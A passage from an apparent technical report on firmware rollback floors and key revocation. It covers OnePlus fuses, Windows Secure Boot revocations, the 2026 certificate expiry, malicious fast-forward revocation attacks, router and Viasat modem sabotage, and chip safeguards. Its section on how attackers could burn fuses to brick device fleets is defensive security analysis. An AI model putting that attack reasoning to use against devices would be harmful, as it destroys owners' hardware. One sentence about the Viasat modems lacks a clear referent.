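Google's handling of the Pixel 6 is the most useful comparison. Its 2022 Android 13 update raised the floor on that series because of a security vulnerability, so owners could not return to the earlier boot loader. Google announced this directly, according to 9to5Google, whereas OnePlus owners learned of their floor from a forum. DroidWin reports that Google has raised the floor on the Pixel 6 series twice. Google also offers a public web tool for reinstalling a Pixel's software, with instructions for handling different versions. An opinion writer at Android Authority held this up as the example OnePlus should have followed. An old image in the second slot is a danger on any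 phone that updates one slot at a time, so a warning only about downgrades does not cover every way a phone can end up with a boot loader it rejects.

DroidWin and Android Authority compare the OnePlus fuse with the one in Samsung's Knox security system, which burns when an owner unlocks the boot loader. In both cases, only a new motherboard restores the original state. But the Knox fuse records the unlocking and does not set a minimum version. According to Android Authority, Samsung's approach does not usually stop the phone from starting.

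### The dispute over downgrades

The security argument for a floor is strongest for stolen phones. A thief who can install an older version of Android may be able to use a flaw that the maker has since fixed to get past the lock screen or extract the owner's data. According to an unconfirmed claim that circulated in January, a vulnerability let people wipe stolen OnePlus phones and sell them as fully working. OnePlus neither confirmed nor denied it. DroidWin reported that Oppo had also closed a hole in emergency download mode that let people unlock the boot loaders of several older Oppo and Realme phones. Hobbyists had valued the hole because it let them unlock these phones, which could also make it useful to a thief.

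Owners object that they can no longer return to older software after a bad update. Android Authority's opinion writer cites updates that drain the battery, bring a graphics driver that works badly with certain software, or remove a feature the owner liked. Custom systems also let people keep using a phone after the maker stops updating it. The writer suspects that OnePlus also wanted to stop resellers from buying cheaper Chinese models, installing the global software and selling them in the West. This is a guess, but a floor combined with locked repair tools would make that trade riskier. DroidWin accepts that a serious flaw can justify a floor and complains mainly that OnePlus never said what the flaw was.

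Much of this complaint is about how OnePlus introduced the floor, and the company could have addressed that part without weakening security. It could have told owners in advance, checked the number before overwriting the boot loader, and had downgrade packages numbered 1 ready on the first day. None of these steps would have helped a thief install files numbered 0. A public repair tool is a harder case, because a thief could use it to wipe a stolen phone. None of these measures would have let owners keep running the old boot loader, which a floor is meant to prevent.

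The question became more pressing for Western owners in July, when OnePlus left the US and Europe and began to wind down OxygenOS (Jonnalagadda, 2026, *It's official*). Its businesses in India and China continue. As official updates stop, a custom system may be the only way to keep one of these phones secure. A OnePlus 13 with a floor of 1 can still run one, because OnePlus has already signed boot loader files that carry that number. If a last official update raised the floor to 2, every custom system would again need newer files from OnePlus.

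## Secure Boot revocations that stopped PCs from starting

In August 2024, a Windows update stopped Linux from starting on some dual-boot PCs. Like the OnePlus updates, it raised the minimum boot loader version that the device would accept. But a PC stores that minimum in rewritable memory, so owners could clear it and start Linux again without replacing hardware.

### How a PC withdraws trust

Secure Boot, the firmware check on the software that starts a PC's operating system, relies on two lists. The db list contains the certificates and file hashes that the firmware trusts, and the dbx list contains those it forbids. (A certificate is a public key packaged with its holder's name and an expiry date.) As ESET explains, a boot program runs only if db covers it and dbx does not. Adding a hash to dbx blocks a single file, while adding a certificate blocks everything signed with its key, much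 like revoking a key on a chip.

Both lists are in rewritable firmware storage, not in fuses. Malware cannot simply edit them, because a change must be signed with a Key Exchange Key. According to Microsoft's *Windows Secure Boot certificate expiration and CA updates*, both Microsoft and the PC's manufacturer can hold such keys, and any holder can change either list. In practice, Microsoft supplies the revocations.

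On most PCs, owners can turn Secure Boot off in a firmware menu, and on many they can also restore the factory lists there. Reformatting the disk does neither, because the lists are not stored on the disk.

### BootHole and the move to version numbers

In July 2020, researchers disclosed BootHole, a flaw in GRUB, the boot loader that most Linux systems use. An attacker with administrator rights or physical access could also put the flawed GRUB on a Windows PC, and the firmware would trust it. Microsoft responded with a dbx update that listed the vulnerable files.

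ESET quotes an estimate by Red Hat's boot loader team that BootHole added 3 certificates and 150 hashes to dbx, the revocation list. These took up 10 kB of the 32 kB that a PC typically has for revocations. Together with earlier entries, the list could reach almost 15 kB, which left room for only one more revocation of that size.

The update also stopped Linux installation and recovery discs from starting if they contained the flawed GRUB. Dell explains in *Additional Information Regarding the "BootHole" (GRUB) Vulnerability* that owners can undo the update by switching the firmware's key management to custom mode, restarting, switching it back and restarting again, which restores the factory dbx. Dell warns that this makes the PC vulnerable again.

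The revocation worked as Microsoft intended, and the discs were out of date. Red Hat had a different problem that summer. Its first patched boot loaders left some customers' machines unable to start, and it had to issue corrected ones. Those machines failed because the new boot loaders were faulty, not because anyone had revoked trust in the old ones.

Since dbx could not keep growing at this rate, Microsoft and its partners turned to version numbers. For Linux, the new scheme depends on a small program called shim. Each Linux distribution (a packaged version of Linux, such as Ubuntu) builds its own boot loader, and signing every one would be slow, so Microsoft signs the distribution's shim instead. Shim contains the distribution's own certificate and uses it to check GRUB, which then checks the core of the operating system.

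The version scheme is called Secure Boot Advanced Targeting, or SBAT. Shim and GRUB each carry a generation number, which their developers raise when they fix a security hole. A variable in the PC's firmware storage records the lowest acceptable generation of each component. Each time the PC starts, shim checks its own number against the minimum, then checks each program it loads the same way. A single number can therefore block every older build of a component, whereas dbx would need a hash for each build.

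This prevents each component from being rolled back below a set minimum, but shim, not the firmware, enforces it. ESET points out that shim versions before 15.3 don't support SBAT and so ignore the minimum. An attacker can install one of these old shims and use it to load an old GRUB. Microsoft therefore still has to block such shims through dbx, as it did in June 2026 with the 11 that ESET had found.

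### The update of August 2024

On 13 August 2024, Microsoft's monthly security update applied a new SBAT minimum to Windows PCs to stop attackers from using old Linux boot loaders against them. A PC with only Windows does not need a Linux boot loader, so blocking the old ones should cause its owner no problems. Microsoft (2024) said the update would skip PCs with both Windows and Linux, but warned that older Linux installation images might stop working.

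Microsoft later explained that the detection had missed "some customized methods of dual-booting" on some machines and applied the minimum where it should not have.

A reader's comment on the report by OSNews lists the new minimums, which included generation 4 for shim and generation 3 for GRUB. Generation 4 corresponds to shim 15.8. This agrees with Canonical's *SBAT self-check failed* (2024), in which the company behind Ubuntu said that the update had revoked every older shim. On an affected PC, an attempt to start Linux then went as follows:

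1. The firmware checked shim against db and dbx. Microsoft's signature was genuine and dbx did not list the file, so the firmware started it.
2. Shim read the new minimum of 4 and compared it with its own generation, which was 3 or lower.
3. Shim refused to continue and displayed "Something has gone seriously wrong: SBAT self-check failed: Security Policy Violation."
4. The PC switched itself off.

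One user quoted in BornCity's *Windows August 2024 update 'paralyzes' Linux boot* (2024) saw the message for about five seconds before the shutdown. Another reported that some older PCs with third-generation Intel processors restarted endlessly without showing it. Windows still worked because its boot manager does not depend on shim. Owners who usually picked a system from a Linux menu could try selecting the Windows boot manager in the firmware's start menu.

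The update went to Windows 10 and 11 and to Windows Server versions from 2012 to 2022. It affected dual-boot installations of every Ubuntu release except 24.04. Machines that ran only Ubuntu were not affected. However, the 24.04 installer still contained shim 15.7, so it would not start on a PC that had received the update unless the owner turned off Secure Boot.

Some OSNews readers blamed the Linux distributions for leaving a two-year-old GRUB flaw unfixed. This is only partly fair, because even someone who downloaded Canonical's newest installer that week would have had the same problem. Other readers objected that Microsoft could decide which boot loaders would run on other people's computers. Blocking the old loaders was reasonable on security grounds, but Microsoft had promised not to do so on these machines and could not reliably identify them.

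Canonical told users to turn off Secure Boot, start Ubuntu and install the newer shim. They then had to restart Ubuntu with Secure Boot still off, so that shim would reset the stored minimum, before turning Secure Boot back on. Microsoft published similar instructions on 22 August, including a Linux command that deletes the stored minimum and a Windows setting that blocks future SBAT updates. BornCity's *Microsoft responds to Linux boot bricked by Windows August 2024 update* (2024) mocked Microsoft's suggestion to check the SBAT status from within Linux. The article's title describes Linux boot as "bricked", but these failures were recoverable.

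Recovery was harder for some people than the instructions suggest. BornCity noted that some motherboards no longer let the owner turn Secure Boot off. In Canonical's discussion thread, a commenter preparing student laptops at a university wrote that some manufacturers require an administrator password or a confirmation code. Another user in the thread said that their PC shut down before they could open the firmware menu, and asked whether Microsoft had bricked it. Removing the drive would probably have helped, since the shim that triggered the shutdown was on it.

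Canonical scheduled a corrected 24.04 installer for 29 August. Microsoft left the faulty settings out of its September update and added further improvements in May 2025. After September, owners of Windows-only PCs had to set a registry key to be sure of having the new minimum. The failure on dual-boot machines thus weakened the default protection for the PCs that the revocation was meant for.

### BlackLotus and a revocation that took years

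Microsoft has been much slower with a larger revocation. BlackLotus is a bootkit, malware that loads before the operating system to control how the system starts. It used a rollback attack with an old Windows boot manager that was not in dbx.

In May 2023, Microsoft began blocking vulnerable boot managers by version number and added others to dbx. Ogbuanya (2024), writing for Microsoft in *Revoking vulnerable Windows boot managers*, reported that it had since found several ways around this protection. Microsoft therefore decided to revoke the whole certificate it had used since 2011 to sign Windows boot managers.

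That certificate covered every Windows boot manager then in use, so PCs needed a replacement first. Microsoft's *How to manage the Windows Boot Manager revocations for Secure Boot changes* (2023), which the company has revised many times, sets out four steps:

1. Add a new certificate, issued in 2023, to db.
2. Install a boot manager signed with the new certificate.
3. Add the 2011 certificate to dbx.
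4. Raise the minimum version of the Windows boot manager that the firmware stores.

Windows enforces this order, but an administrator can bypass it by writing to dbx manually. Ogbuanya warns that a PC that receives the third step without the first will not start.

Even when the steps are done in the right order, the third blocks recovery drives and installation media that still carry the old boot manager. A server that starts PCs over a network cannot switch to the new boot files until every PC it serves trusts the 2023 certificate. Until it switches, any PC that has already revoked the 2011 certificate will not start from the old files.

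Some machines' firmware also handles the changes badly. Microsoft found that x86 virtual machines running on VMware with Secure Boot enabled would fail to start after the changes were applied. It blocked the changes on some HP computers until their owners updated the firmware, and on devices with Qualcomm's firmware until a fix was available. It told organisations to test one device of each type before applying the changes more widely.

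Microsoft began a test phase in April 2024 and encouraged customers to deploy the changes from July 2024. It said it would not make the revocation compulsory before January 2026 and would give at least six months' notice. In the summer of 2026, more than three years after the first update, it had still not announced a date.

This caution has probably prevented many failed starts, but an attacker can still use the old boot managers on any PC where the third step has not been applied. The attackers who broke into Central Asian diplomatic networks exploited a similar gap.

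Microsoft describes the changes as irreversible for as long as the owner keeps using Secure Boot. If a PC no longer starts, the owner can turn Secure Boot off, restore the factory keys, repair the boot files and turn Secure Boot on again. But restoring the factory keys can also stop a PC from starting, because it removes the 2023 certificate from db and the firmware no longer trusts the new boot manager on the disk. The owner can put the certificate back by running a Microsoft repair program from a USB drive.

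### The certificates that expired in 2026

The 2011 certificates also had expiry dates, all of which fell in 2026. Notebookcheck listed them before the first one passed.

| Certificate | What Microsoft used it to approve | Expiry date |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft Corporation KEK CA 2011 | Changes to db and dbx | 24 June |
| Microsoft UEFI CA 2011 | Other companies' boot software, including shim | 27 June |
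| Microsoft Windows Production PCA 2011 | Windows boot managers | 19 October |

PCs kept starting after these dates. Secure Boot ignores a certificate's expiry date when it checks a signature, according to ESET. Software signed with an expired certificate still runs as long as the certificate is in db and dbx blocks neither the certificate nor the file. Maldonado's *Los certificados Secure Boot de Windows caducan y la seguridad se resiente* (2026) and WindowsForum's *How to Check and Update Secure Boot Certificates* (2026) confirmed after the October date that PCs without the new certificates could still start.

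These PCs can no longer receive new boot protections. Microsoft's *When Secure Boot certificates expire on Windows devices* (2026) lists fixes for the boot software and new revocations among the updates they will miss. Without those revocations, the PCs will go on trusting boot loaders that later turn out to be unsafe.

Installing the replacement certificates was riskier than letting the old ones expire. Microsoft (2025) warned that a few of the PCs it updates automatically might not start after receiving the new certificates, and that their owners might need to turn Secure Boot off.

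Microsoft (2026) said in a June notice that it had also paused the change on PCs with a known fault and blocked it on others whose hardware or firmware could not accept it automatically. Collins (2026), in *Watch out Windows users, a Secure Boot update has been blocked*, noted that some older devices might never get the change because their manufacturers no longer supplied updates. Those PCs continued to start as before.

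The new certificates could fail to install on virtual machines running on Microsoft's Hyper-V, with an error that the storage was write-protected, according to Microsoft's *Known issues and resolutions for Secure Boot certificates updates* (2026). Microsoft fixed this in March and April 2026.

That spring, some of HP's business PCs kept asking for the recovery key to BitLocker, the disk encryption built into Windows. BitLocker can demand this key when something about the start-up has changed. Users could enter it and reach the desktop, but the PC asked for it again at the next restart. Windows Latest's *HP confirms premium laptops are stuck in BitLocker recovery loops* (2026) attributed the problem, which is easy to confuse with a revocation, to a faulty firmware update from HP.

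Neowin's *Dell HP PCs ran into endless reboot BitLocker recovery loops* linked the fault more closely to the certificates, reporting that it appeared on machines where the new ones had not installed properly. In both accounts, a failed update caused the problem, not a revocation.

HP recommended installing its latest firmware and the new certificates before the monthly Windows updates. One organisation with 5,000 HP devices did roughly this, according to *BitLocker Prompt Issue After June Patch KB5094126*. The organisation found that nearly 4,800 of the devices were on the same firmware version, paused the rollout, updated the firmware and then forced the certificate change.

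### What fuses would have changed

On a server that keeps these records in fuses and has no setting to turn the check off, some of the PC failures would have been permanent, while others would only have lasted longer.

In the August 2024 case, the server would have permanently required shim generation 4 or later. Shim 15.8 already existed with Microsoft's signature, so the server would not have been bricked straight away, but someone would have had to put that shim on its drive without using the Linux system, which no longer started. One user in Canonical's thread managed this on virtual machines by copying the newer shim onto an installation drive, which then started with Secure Boot on.

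Canonical did not plan to make the new shim generally available for Ubuntu 20.04 and 22.04 until 29 August, 16 days after the Windows update. In the meantime, PC owners could turn off Secure Boot and keep working. A server installation might never have started again if the makers of its distribution had disbanded, although the hardware could still have run another system.

BootHole's revocation list would hardly have fitted into fuses. Each hash has 256 bits, so 150 of them would need 38,400 fuses, more than twice the minimum number on the Silicon Labs microcontrollers described earlier. A designer would have to revoke by version or by key instead. With revocations stored in fuses, the server's owner could not have restored the factory list, so the old recovery discs would have been permanently useless.

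The BlackLotus revocation could have bricked the server if a faulty tool had burned the revocation of the 2011 certificate before the server had the 2023 one. The server would then have trusted only a certificate that it had also revoked, so Microsoft could not have signed a boot manager that it would accept. The owner would have had to replace the hardware unless there was another way to add the new certificate. On a PC, the owner can usually fix the same mistake in the firmware menu. A PC can also have the opposite fault, in which restoring the factory keys removes the certificate it needs, but the server would avoid this.

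The expiry dates would have made no difference, since a burned fuse records no date. But revoking the old certificates on the day they expired would have stopped every machine that still depended on them, including those that Microsoft had held back. PC owners could have turned off the Secure Boot check, but the fused servers would have needed a new certificate and new boot software, which their manufacturers might no longer supply.

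HP's fault would have been no worse on a server with fuses, provided that the faulty firmware had not also raised the rollback floor.

The firmware settings that let owners start their PCs again also help an attacker who can reach the firmware menu. With Secure Boot off, even an unsigned boot loader will run, and restoring the factory dbx makes the PC accept revoked boot loaders again. Dell advises setting a firmware password for this reason. A home user can often accept the risk, because the person at the keyboard is usually the owner. Designers of data-centre chips cannot assume this, so a similar override on a server would need protection against the people the fuses are meant to stop.

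## Deliberate bricking and what an attacker would need

OnePlus and Microsoft meant their changes to make devices safer, but some phones and PCs stopped starting as a side effect. An attacker could use the same mechanisms to brick devices deliberately by revoking good keys or raising a rollback floor.

### What counts as malicious revocation

Malicious revocation means revoking keys or raising a rollback floor so that devices refuse firmware their owners want to run. Both the firmware and the hardware may be undamaged.

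An attacker who wipes a device by erasing or overwriting its firmware leaves the chip's acceptance test unchanged, so anyone who can copy a good image back onto the device can restore it. After a malicious revocation, by contrast, the old image fails the test however often the owner reinstalls it. If an attacker physically destroys a component with too high a voltage, no image will restore the device, regardless of who signs it.

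An attacker who wants a ransom usually needs to cause harm they can reverse, because victims pay to have it undone. Nobody can reverse a burned fuse, so the attacker would have to threaten the damage and demand payment beforehand. The exception is an attacker who holds the only key the chip still accepts, who could sell signed firmware after the fuses are burned.

### The fast-forward attack

The closest published description of this kind of attack comes from software distribution. The Update Framework is a design for update systems that limits the damage when someone breaks into the server or steals a key. The Update Framework's *Security* defines a fast-forward attack as raising the version numbers in the update records far beyond their current values. Users' computers then reject later genuine updates as outdated.

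*Mercury* (Kuppusamy, Diaz and Cappos, 2017) describes the attack as a side effect of a defence against rollback that uses less bandwidth than earlier ones. The defence is meant for public software collections such as PyPI, which distributes Python packages. The server signs a list with a version number for each project, and each user's computer keeps the last list it received. When a new list arrives, the computer checks that no project's number has fallen. Before installing a package, it also checks that the number in the project's own file, which the developers sign, matches the one in the list.

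The server must sign a new list whenever a project changes, so it holds the signing key, and an intruder on the server can use that key. Suppose a project is at version 2 and the intruder signs a list that puts it at 1,000. The computer stores the new list because no version number in it has decreased. It then refuses to install the package because the developers' file is still numbered 2. After the administrators regain control, the computer also rejects a correct list with the number 3, since 3 is lower than 1,000.

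Kuppusamy and colleagues considered this much less serious than a rollback attack, as long as there is a secure way to recover, because it only blocks installation. An intruder who controls the server could do the same by sending nothing.

In their design, the administrators restore the project files from an offline backup and replace the server's signing key. A quorum of offline keys signs the announcement of the new key, so the intruder cannot forge the announcement. Under the specification of The Update Framework, a computer that receives the new key deletes its stored lists, including the inflated numbers, and downloads a new list. On PyPI, each returning user would have had to download about 320 kB, roughly half the size of an average package. Uptane, a standard for updating vehicle software, includes the same step.

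Deleting the stored version numbers would normally be dangerous, because without them a computer cannot detect an older version. It is acceptable here because only the holders of the offline keys can trigger the deletion, and they do so after restoring the server.

### Why fuses rule out the remedy

Only half of this remedy works on a chip with a fused rollback floor. The maker can revoke a stolen key and sign with another, if the chip has one in reserve. But nobody can delete the inflated floor, and the chip applies it to every image, whichever key signed it. So the condition Kuppusamy and colleagues set for not worrying much about the attack isn't met, at least for the record itself.

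The attack also does more harm on a chip. A package manager checks version numbers when it installs software, so programs already on the computer keep running, but a boot ROM checks them at every start. If an attacker raises the minimum version number above that of the installed firmware, the device stops working at its next restart. Uptane ranks making a vehicle's control units fail as a more severe attack goal than blocking their updates. A fast-forward attack can do both when the minimum version number is stored in fuses.

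The Update Framework warns that if version numbers have a maximum, an attacker could set one so high that the system could never download another update. Each new version of its timestamp file must have a higher number than the last, so nothing could follow the maximum. The chips described earlier are less vulnerable to this because they accept an image whose number equals the floor. Even if the floor is set to the maximum, their makers can still match it.

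Chip designers know about the danger. In 2020, Intel engineers contributed an entry on changeable version numbers to the catalogue of common security weaknesses maintained by MITRE, a US non-profit organisation. The entry, *CWE-1328*, is mainly about attackers who lower the number to bring back vulnerable firmware, and it rates the likelihood of that harm as high. It also lists the harm of an attacker raising the number to prevent future upgrades, but gives no likelihood for it.

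MITRE recommends storing the number in fuses and strictly controlling who can write to them. The fuses stop anyone from lowering the number but not from raising it, and they make any increase permanent, so only the write controls can protect against a fast-forward attack.

Microchip's *Revocation Table*, part of the documentation for a family of microcontrollers, warns that unauthorised changes to the table could invalidate good keys and stop a device from starting. The company recommends keeping the table in memory that software can write but not erase. This prevents an attacker from restoring a revoked key, but it also prevents the maker from restoring a key that an attacker has revoked.

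### How an attacker could get the fuses burned

An attacker might steal a signing key, take over the maker's release process, act through an insider or a coerced vendor, or exploit software that can write fuses. These routes differ in how many devices they reach and whether the maker can repair the damage.

Signing keys have leaked from MSI, Clevo and other companies. An attacker with a leaked key can put any version number in an image and sign it. On a chip that automatically raises its version floor to match a new image, that signature is enough to authorise the burn, unless the chip also requires the owner's signature. But the attacker still has to get the image onto the devices, either by breaking into them one at a time or through a system that manages many of them.

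Spare keys may not help the maker recover. Microchip points out that if a company keeps all its private keys in the same hardware security module under the same access controls, an attacker who compromises that system could obtain them all. The Update Framework similarly warns that safe recovery is "nearly impossible" once attackers hold enough of its most important keys to meet the required number of signatures.

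A stolen key can also harm a fleet even if the thief never revokes any keys. If the chips have no other usable key, the maker must either keep trusting the stolen one or brick every chip by revoking it.

An attacker who takes over the maker's release process does not need a copy of the key. A hardware security module stops people from copying keys, but it will sign whatever an authorised system submits. With a genuine signature and the maker's own distribution channel, the attacker could reach the whole fleet at once. The malicious change might be just a wrong version number, which a reviewer could easily mistake for a typo.

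An employee who can approve releases could do the same without breaking in. Requiring several people to sign makes this harder for one dishonest employee, but it offers less protection if a government orders the whole company to act, because all the signers may comply. The resulting firmware would have a valid signature, so the devices would accept it.

An attacker who exploits software that can write fuses may not need a signing key. How much they gain by taking over the running firmware depends on the design. On a Caliptra chip, the core firmware cannot set its own floor, but it does burn key revocations, so the chip needs separate protection for revocations.

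Espressif offers an optional setting that revokes a key after a failed signature check. Someone who can tamper with a device's storage might also be able to exploit this setting to disable the device.

An attacker who only exploits a flaw in the running firmware does not get the maker's private keys. The maker can still sign new images, and the damage depends on which fuses the attacker burned and whether those images can reach the devices.

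### A rollback floor pushed to its maximum

Suppose a fleet's rollback floor is 7, the fuse field has 32 steps, and the devices run release 9. An attacker takes over software that can write to this field and burns the remaining 25 steps.

The devices may keep running until they restart, because the chip checks the floor only when it starts. If the maker notices in time, it can install a suitable image before then. Otherwise, each device will refuse release 9 at its next restart, since 9 is less than 32. A power cut or scheduled maintenance could then stop much of the fleet at once, long after the attack.

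To restore the devices, the maker can take the code from release 9, fix the flaw the attacker used, number the result 32 and sign it. Unlike The Update Framework's remedy, this doesn't require the chip to erase anything it has stored.

The attack does lasting damage because the floor can no longer rise above 32. It still blocks every image numbered below 32, but it can never exclude an image that the maker issues after the attack. If one of those recovery images turns out to have a security hole, devices will still accept it even after the maker releases a fix.

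The maker could still block the flawed image by changing keys, but only while the chip has spare ones. If the attacker used a stolen key, the maker would have to revoke that key anyway, so it should sign the first recovery image with a different key.

Whether the devices are bricked depends on what else has happened:

| Situation after the floor reaches 32 | Can the device start again? |
|---|---|
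| The maker can sign an image numbered 32 and deliver it | Yes |
| The maker can sign the image, but updates no longer reach the device | Only if a technician can load it another way |
| The maker has lost the private keys for every key the chip still accepts | Only if someone finds a backup |
| The attacker has also revoked every key the chip recognises | No |

Raising the floor is therefore not enough to brick a fleet whose maker is still in business and has a working recovery route, but it is enough for a fleet whose maker is gone, because nobody can sign an image numbered 32. An attacker who can revoke every key does not need to raise the floor.

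Even if every device can be recovered, the attack could cause a long outage. The maker has to prepare and test a new image, and technicians may have to visit devices that cannot start well enough to download it.

### Routers disabled in October 2023

Attackers have disabled large numbers of devices, although nobody has shown that they burned fuses in the cases below. These cases are still evidence about who might want to disable a fleet and how they could reach it.

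Between 25 and 27 October 2023, hundreds of thousands of home and small-office routers at a single US internet provider went offline. *The Pumpkin Eclipse* (2024), an investigation by Black Lotus Labs, the security research team at the telecoms company Lumen, found that 49% of the provider's modems had disappeared from public internet scans. Owners of two ActionTec models reported a steady red light, and customer support told them the whole unit needed replacing.

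The number of routers lost is uncertain. IT Brew's *Lumen reports rare tailor-made router compromise and the security you can control* (2024) gave the original figure of more than 600,000. In June 2024, Black Lotus Labs revised its account, saying that the attack had mainly affected ActionTec routers and that the provider itself may have taken other models offline to limit the damage. The number of internet addresses with ActionTec devices fell by about 179,000 in the scans.

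Black Lotus Labs traced the attack to Chalubo, malware that gives an intruder remote control of a device and can download and run other programs. The team did not find out how the attackers first got in or recover the program that did the damage. It inferred that this program had corrupted the firmware, because the routers had to be replaced.

Black Lotus Labs was highly confident that the attack was deliberate. It argued that a manufacturer's faulty update would have affected the same models at other providers too. That argument weakened once the damage turned out to be mostly confined to one manufacturer's routers, because a provider can also send a faulty update to its own customers. There is better evidence of an attack in the fact that devices on the network had contacted the servers that distributed the malware.

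The motive is unknown. Black Lotus Labs concluded that the attackers wanted to cause an outage but found no link to a government or any known destructive group. Over 330,000 internet addresses worldwide showed signs of Chalubo infection that October, but the destruction was limited to one provider's network. The attackers seem to have chosen that provider and could perhaps have disabled many more devices.

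The case does not show what would happen if someone burned fuses at this scale. Without a copy of the destructive program, outsiders cannot check exactly what it changed. The replacements do not show that the routers were beyond repair, because a provider may replace a router that a technician could have repaired with the right tools.

### Viasat's modems in February 2022

This happened to many of the satellite modems disabled on 24 February 2022, the day Russia launched its full-scale invasion of Ukraine. Viasat's *KA-SAT Network cyber attack overview* (2022) explains that the attackers used a misconfigured remote-access system to enter the network used to manage the modems. They then sent legitimate management commands to a large number of modems at once. The commands overwrote important data in the modems' flash memory, so the modems could no longer connect.

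CyberScoop's *Satellite hack on eve of Ukraine war was a coordinated, multi-pronged assault* reported a Viasat executive's later statement that the attack had disabled 40,000 to 45,000 of the 110,000 to 120,000 modems on the network. US and Ukrainian officials blamed Russia. Ukraine's military relied on the service, so the attacker had a clear reason to interrupt it then, but the attack also cut off tens of thousands of customers elsewhere in Europe.

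Viasat said that the modems were "not permanently unusable" and that a factory reset could fully restore them. It repaired some with updates over the satellite link, but by the end of March it had also shipped nearly 30,000 replacements because this was the quickest way to get customers back online. Reversemode's *Viasat incident* (2022), an independent examination, supports the company's account of the damage. It compared the flash memory of an attacked modem with that of a working one and found that a destructive pattern had corrupted the attacked modem's memory.

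Viasat found no evidence that the attackers had tampered with its firmware images or used its normal update process. The attackers reached about a third or more of the fleet, as far as is known without a stolen signing key. A network that can send commands to every device may therefore be as attractive a target as the system that signs updates. But the attackers overwrote ordinary storage, and they may not have been able to burn fuses through the same network, because a chip may require a signature first.

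The attackers also tried to delay the recovery. According to CyberScoop, they flooded Viasat's servers with more than 100,000 requests in five minutes, so that disconnected modems could not rejoin the network. After a malicious revocation, similar interference could keep the maker's new firmware from reaching devices that would otherwise accept it.

Wiping the modems was enough for an attacker who mainly wanted to disrupt communications at the start of an invasion. An attacker who wanted the loss to last longer could burn fuses, but that would take the extra work of obtaining a key or finding a flaw in software that can write fuses.

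### Remote control of servers

Data-centre servers have their own management network. Most contain a baseboard management controller, a small computer on the motherboard that lets administrators operate the server remotely even when its operating system is not running. An attacker who takes over the controller gets the same powers.

In March 2025, the security company Eclypsium disclosed a flaw in MegaRAC, AMI's controller software, that let attackers log in remotely without a password. Eclypsium's *A Historic First* reported that this was the first management controller flaw that CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, had added to its list of flaws attackers were already exploiting. The official record, NIST's *CVE-2024-54085*, dates the listing to 25 June, with a 16 July deadline for fixing the flaw.

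According to Eclypsium, attackers could use the flaw to alter firmware, restart servers endlessly or permanently damage hardware with excessive voltage. Eclypsium sells protection against such attacks and describes them dramatically, but Greenbone, which makes a vulnerability scanner, lists much the same effects. Greenbone also says the exploit worked on server models from HPE and Asus, among others. CISA lists the flaw as exploited, but the listing doesn't show that anyone used it to destroy servers.

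In *A 13-year-old flaw is exposing tens of thousands of data center management systems*, Plumb (2026) reported that researchers had found over 36,000 internet-exposed controllers vulnerable to an old flaw. In August 2026, TechRadar's *Buggy microcontrollers making up some of the world's most important servers* covered more than a dozen new flaws that the security company runZero had disclosed in controllers from HPE, Dell, Supermicro and other manufacturers. runZero counted 86,000 controllers exposed to the internet, though not all of them were necessarily vulnerable. In *Lights Out*, todb (2026) described further flaws that runZero had found in OpenBMC, an open-source alternative, including one that let attackers bypass the login.

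These flaws let attackers reach many servers but not sign firmware. If a chip burns its fuses only for an image with a valid signature, a hijacked controller cannot raise the floor by itself. An attacker who also had a stolen signing key could use the controllers to deliver a malicious image to those servers.

An attacker who has hijacked the controller could also block the repair. On servers where the controller supplies the chip's firmware at start-up, the attacker could withhold the new image the chip needs. The owner would first have to regain control of the controller, and if the attacker had also damaged the controller's firmware, a technician might have to repair each server by hand.

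## Safeguards built into chips and what each one costs

Chip designers can make some harmful fuse burns impossible, no matter who requests them. The maker then cannot make those burns either, even when a key has leaked or old firmware is dangerous. Other safeguards leave the fuses writable but restrict which code can write to them, or give the maker time to notice a mistake.

### A last key that nobody can revoke

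A chip that has revoked all its keys cannot be repaired. NVIDIA prevents this on Jetson Thor, a computer module for robots. According to NVIDIA's *PKC Key Revocation*, Thor recognises 16 public keys, numbered 0 to 15, and can revoke any of them except key 15. The older Jetson Orin has three keys, and the last one cannot be revoked either. On the Orin, manufacturers must also turn on rollback protection, because earlier software could undermine a revocation.

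A permanent key protects against both a mistaken setting and an attacker, but it does not guarantee that the device will start. The manufacturer still needs the private half of key 15 and a working image numbered at or above the rollback floor.

The drawback is that nobody can withdraw key 15 if it leaks. A thief could use it to sign firmware for every Thor in the fleet for as long as the hardware lasts. The manufacturer can reduce this risk by storing key 15 apart from the others and signing ordinary releases with lower-numbered keys. In NVIDIA's worked example, the active key goes no higher than 14, which leaves key 15 in reserve.

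The manufacturer in that example wants to revoke keys 0, 1 and 5, so it sets one bit for each in a revocation field, giving 100011 in binary. With NVIDIA's revocation policy switched on, the chip revokes only keys numbered below the active one, so the manufacturer must also choose an active key above 5. If it chose key 2 by mistake, the chip would revoke keys 0 and 1 but keep accepting key 5.

This ordering stops a release from revoking the key it depends on. It should also limit the damage a thief can do. If the active key is the one that signs the release, someone who has stolen only key 3 can revoke keys 0, 1 and 2, which leaves the manufacturer with keys 4 to 15. A thief with key 14 could revoke every key below it. The manufacturer could then revoke key 14 only by making key 15 active, and would have to sign every later release with that key, which can't be revoked.

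Intel's *AN 933* (2020) describes separate sets of cancellation fuses for Intel's signature and the owner's signatures on Stratix 10, a chip whose circuits the owner can reconfigure. An owner who cancels the wrong one of its own keys therefore does not block Intel's firmware, although the chip may still reject the owner's design.

Protection against defective fuses can reduce the number of spare keys. CHIPS Alliance recommends storing each of Caliptra's revocation bits in two or three fuses, like the bits of the floor. A single stray 1 would then revoke a good key. For one type of quantum-resistant key, the reference design has 32 revocation fuses, so storing each bit twice leaves room for only 16 keys.

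### Protecting the spare firmware slot

Revoking a key can also disable a device's fallback. Thor has two firmware slots, and the idle one may still hold firmware signed with the old key. If the manufacturer tries to revoke a key that the idle slot uses, the chip leaves that key alone. An over-the-air revocation therefore takes two updates:

1. The manufacturer installs the new firmware in the idle slot.
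2. The device starts from that slot, and the other slot becomes idle.
3. The manufacturer installs the new firmware there as well.
4. The device restarts, and its early boot code burns the revocation.

Each device starts from the new firmware at least once before it loses the old key, so a half-finished update cannot leave it with an unusable fallback.

The check covers only keys. A fallback image with an acceptable signature can still crash or have a version number below the rollback floor. The version problem was a possible danger on OnePlus phones that had updated only one slot. Preventing it would require a similar check on version numbers before raising the floor.

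The chip keeps trusting the leaked key until both updates are complete. An attacker who can write to the idle slot may be able to delay revocation by putting firmware signed with that key there. Devices that miss the second update also keep trusting the key, so the manufacturer has to check which ones have revoked it.

### Fuses that software cannot write

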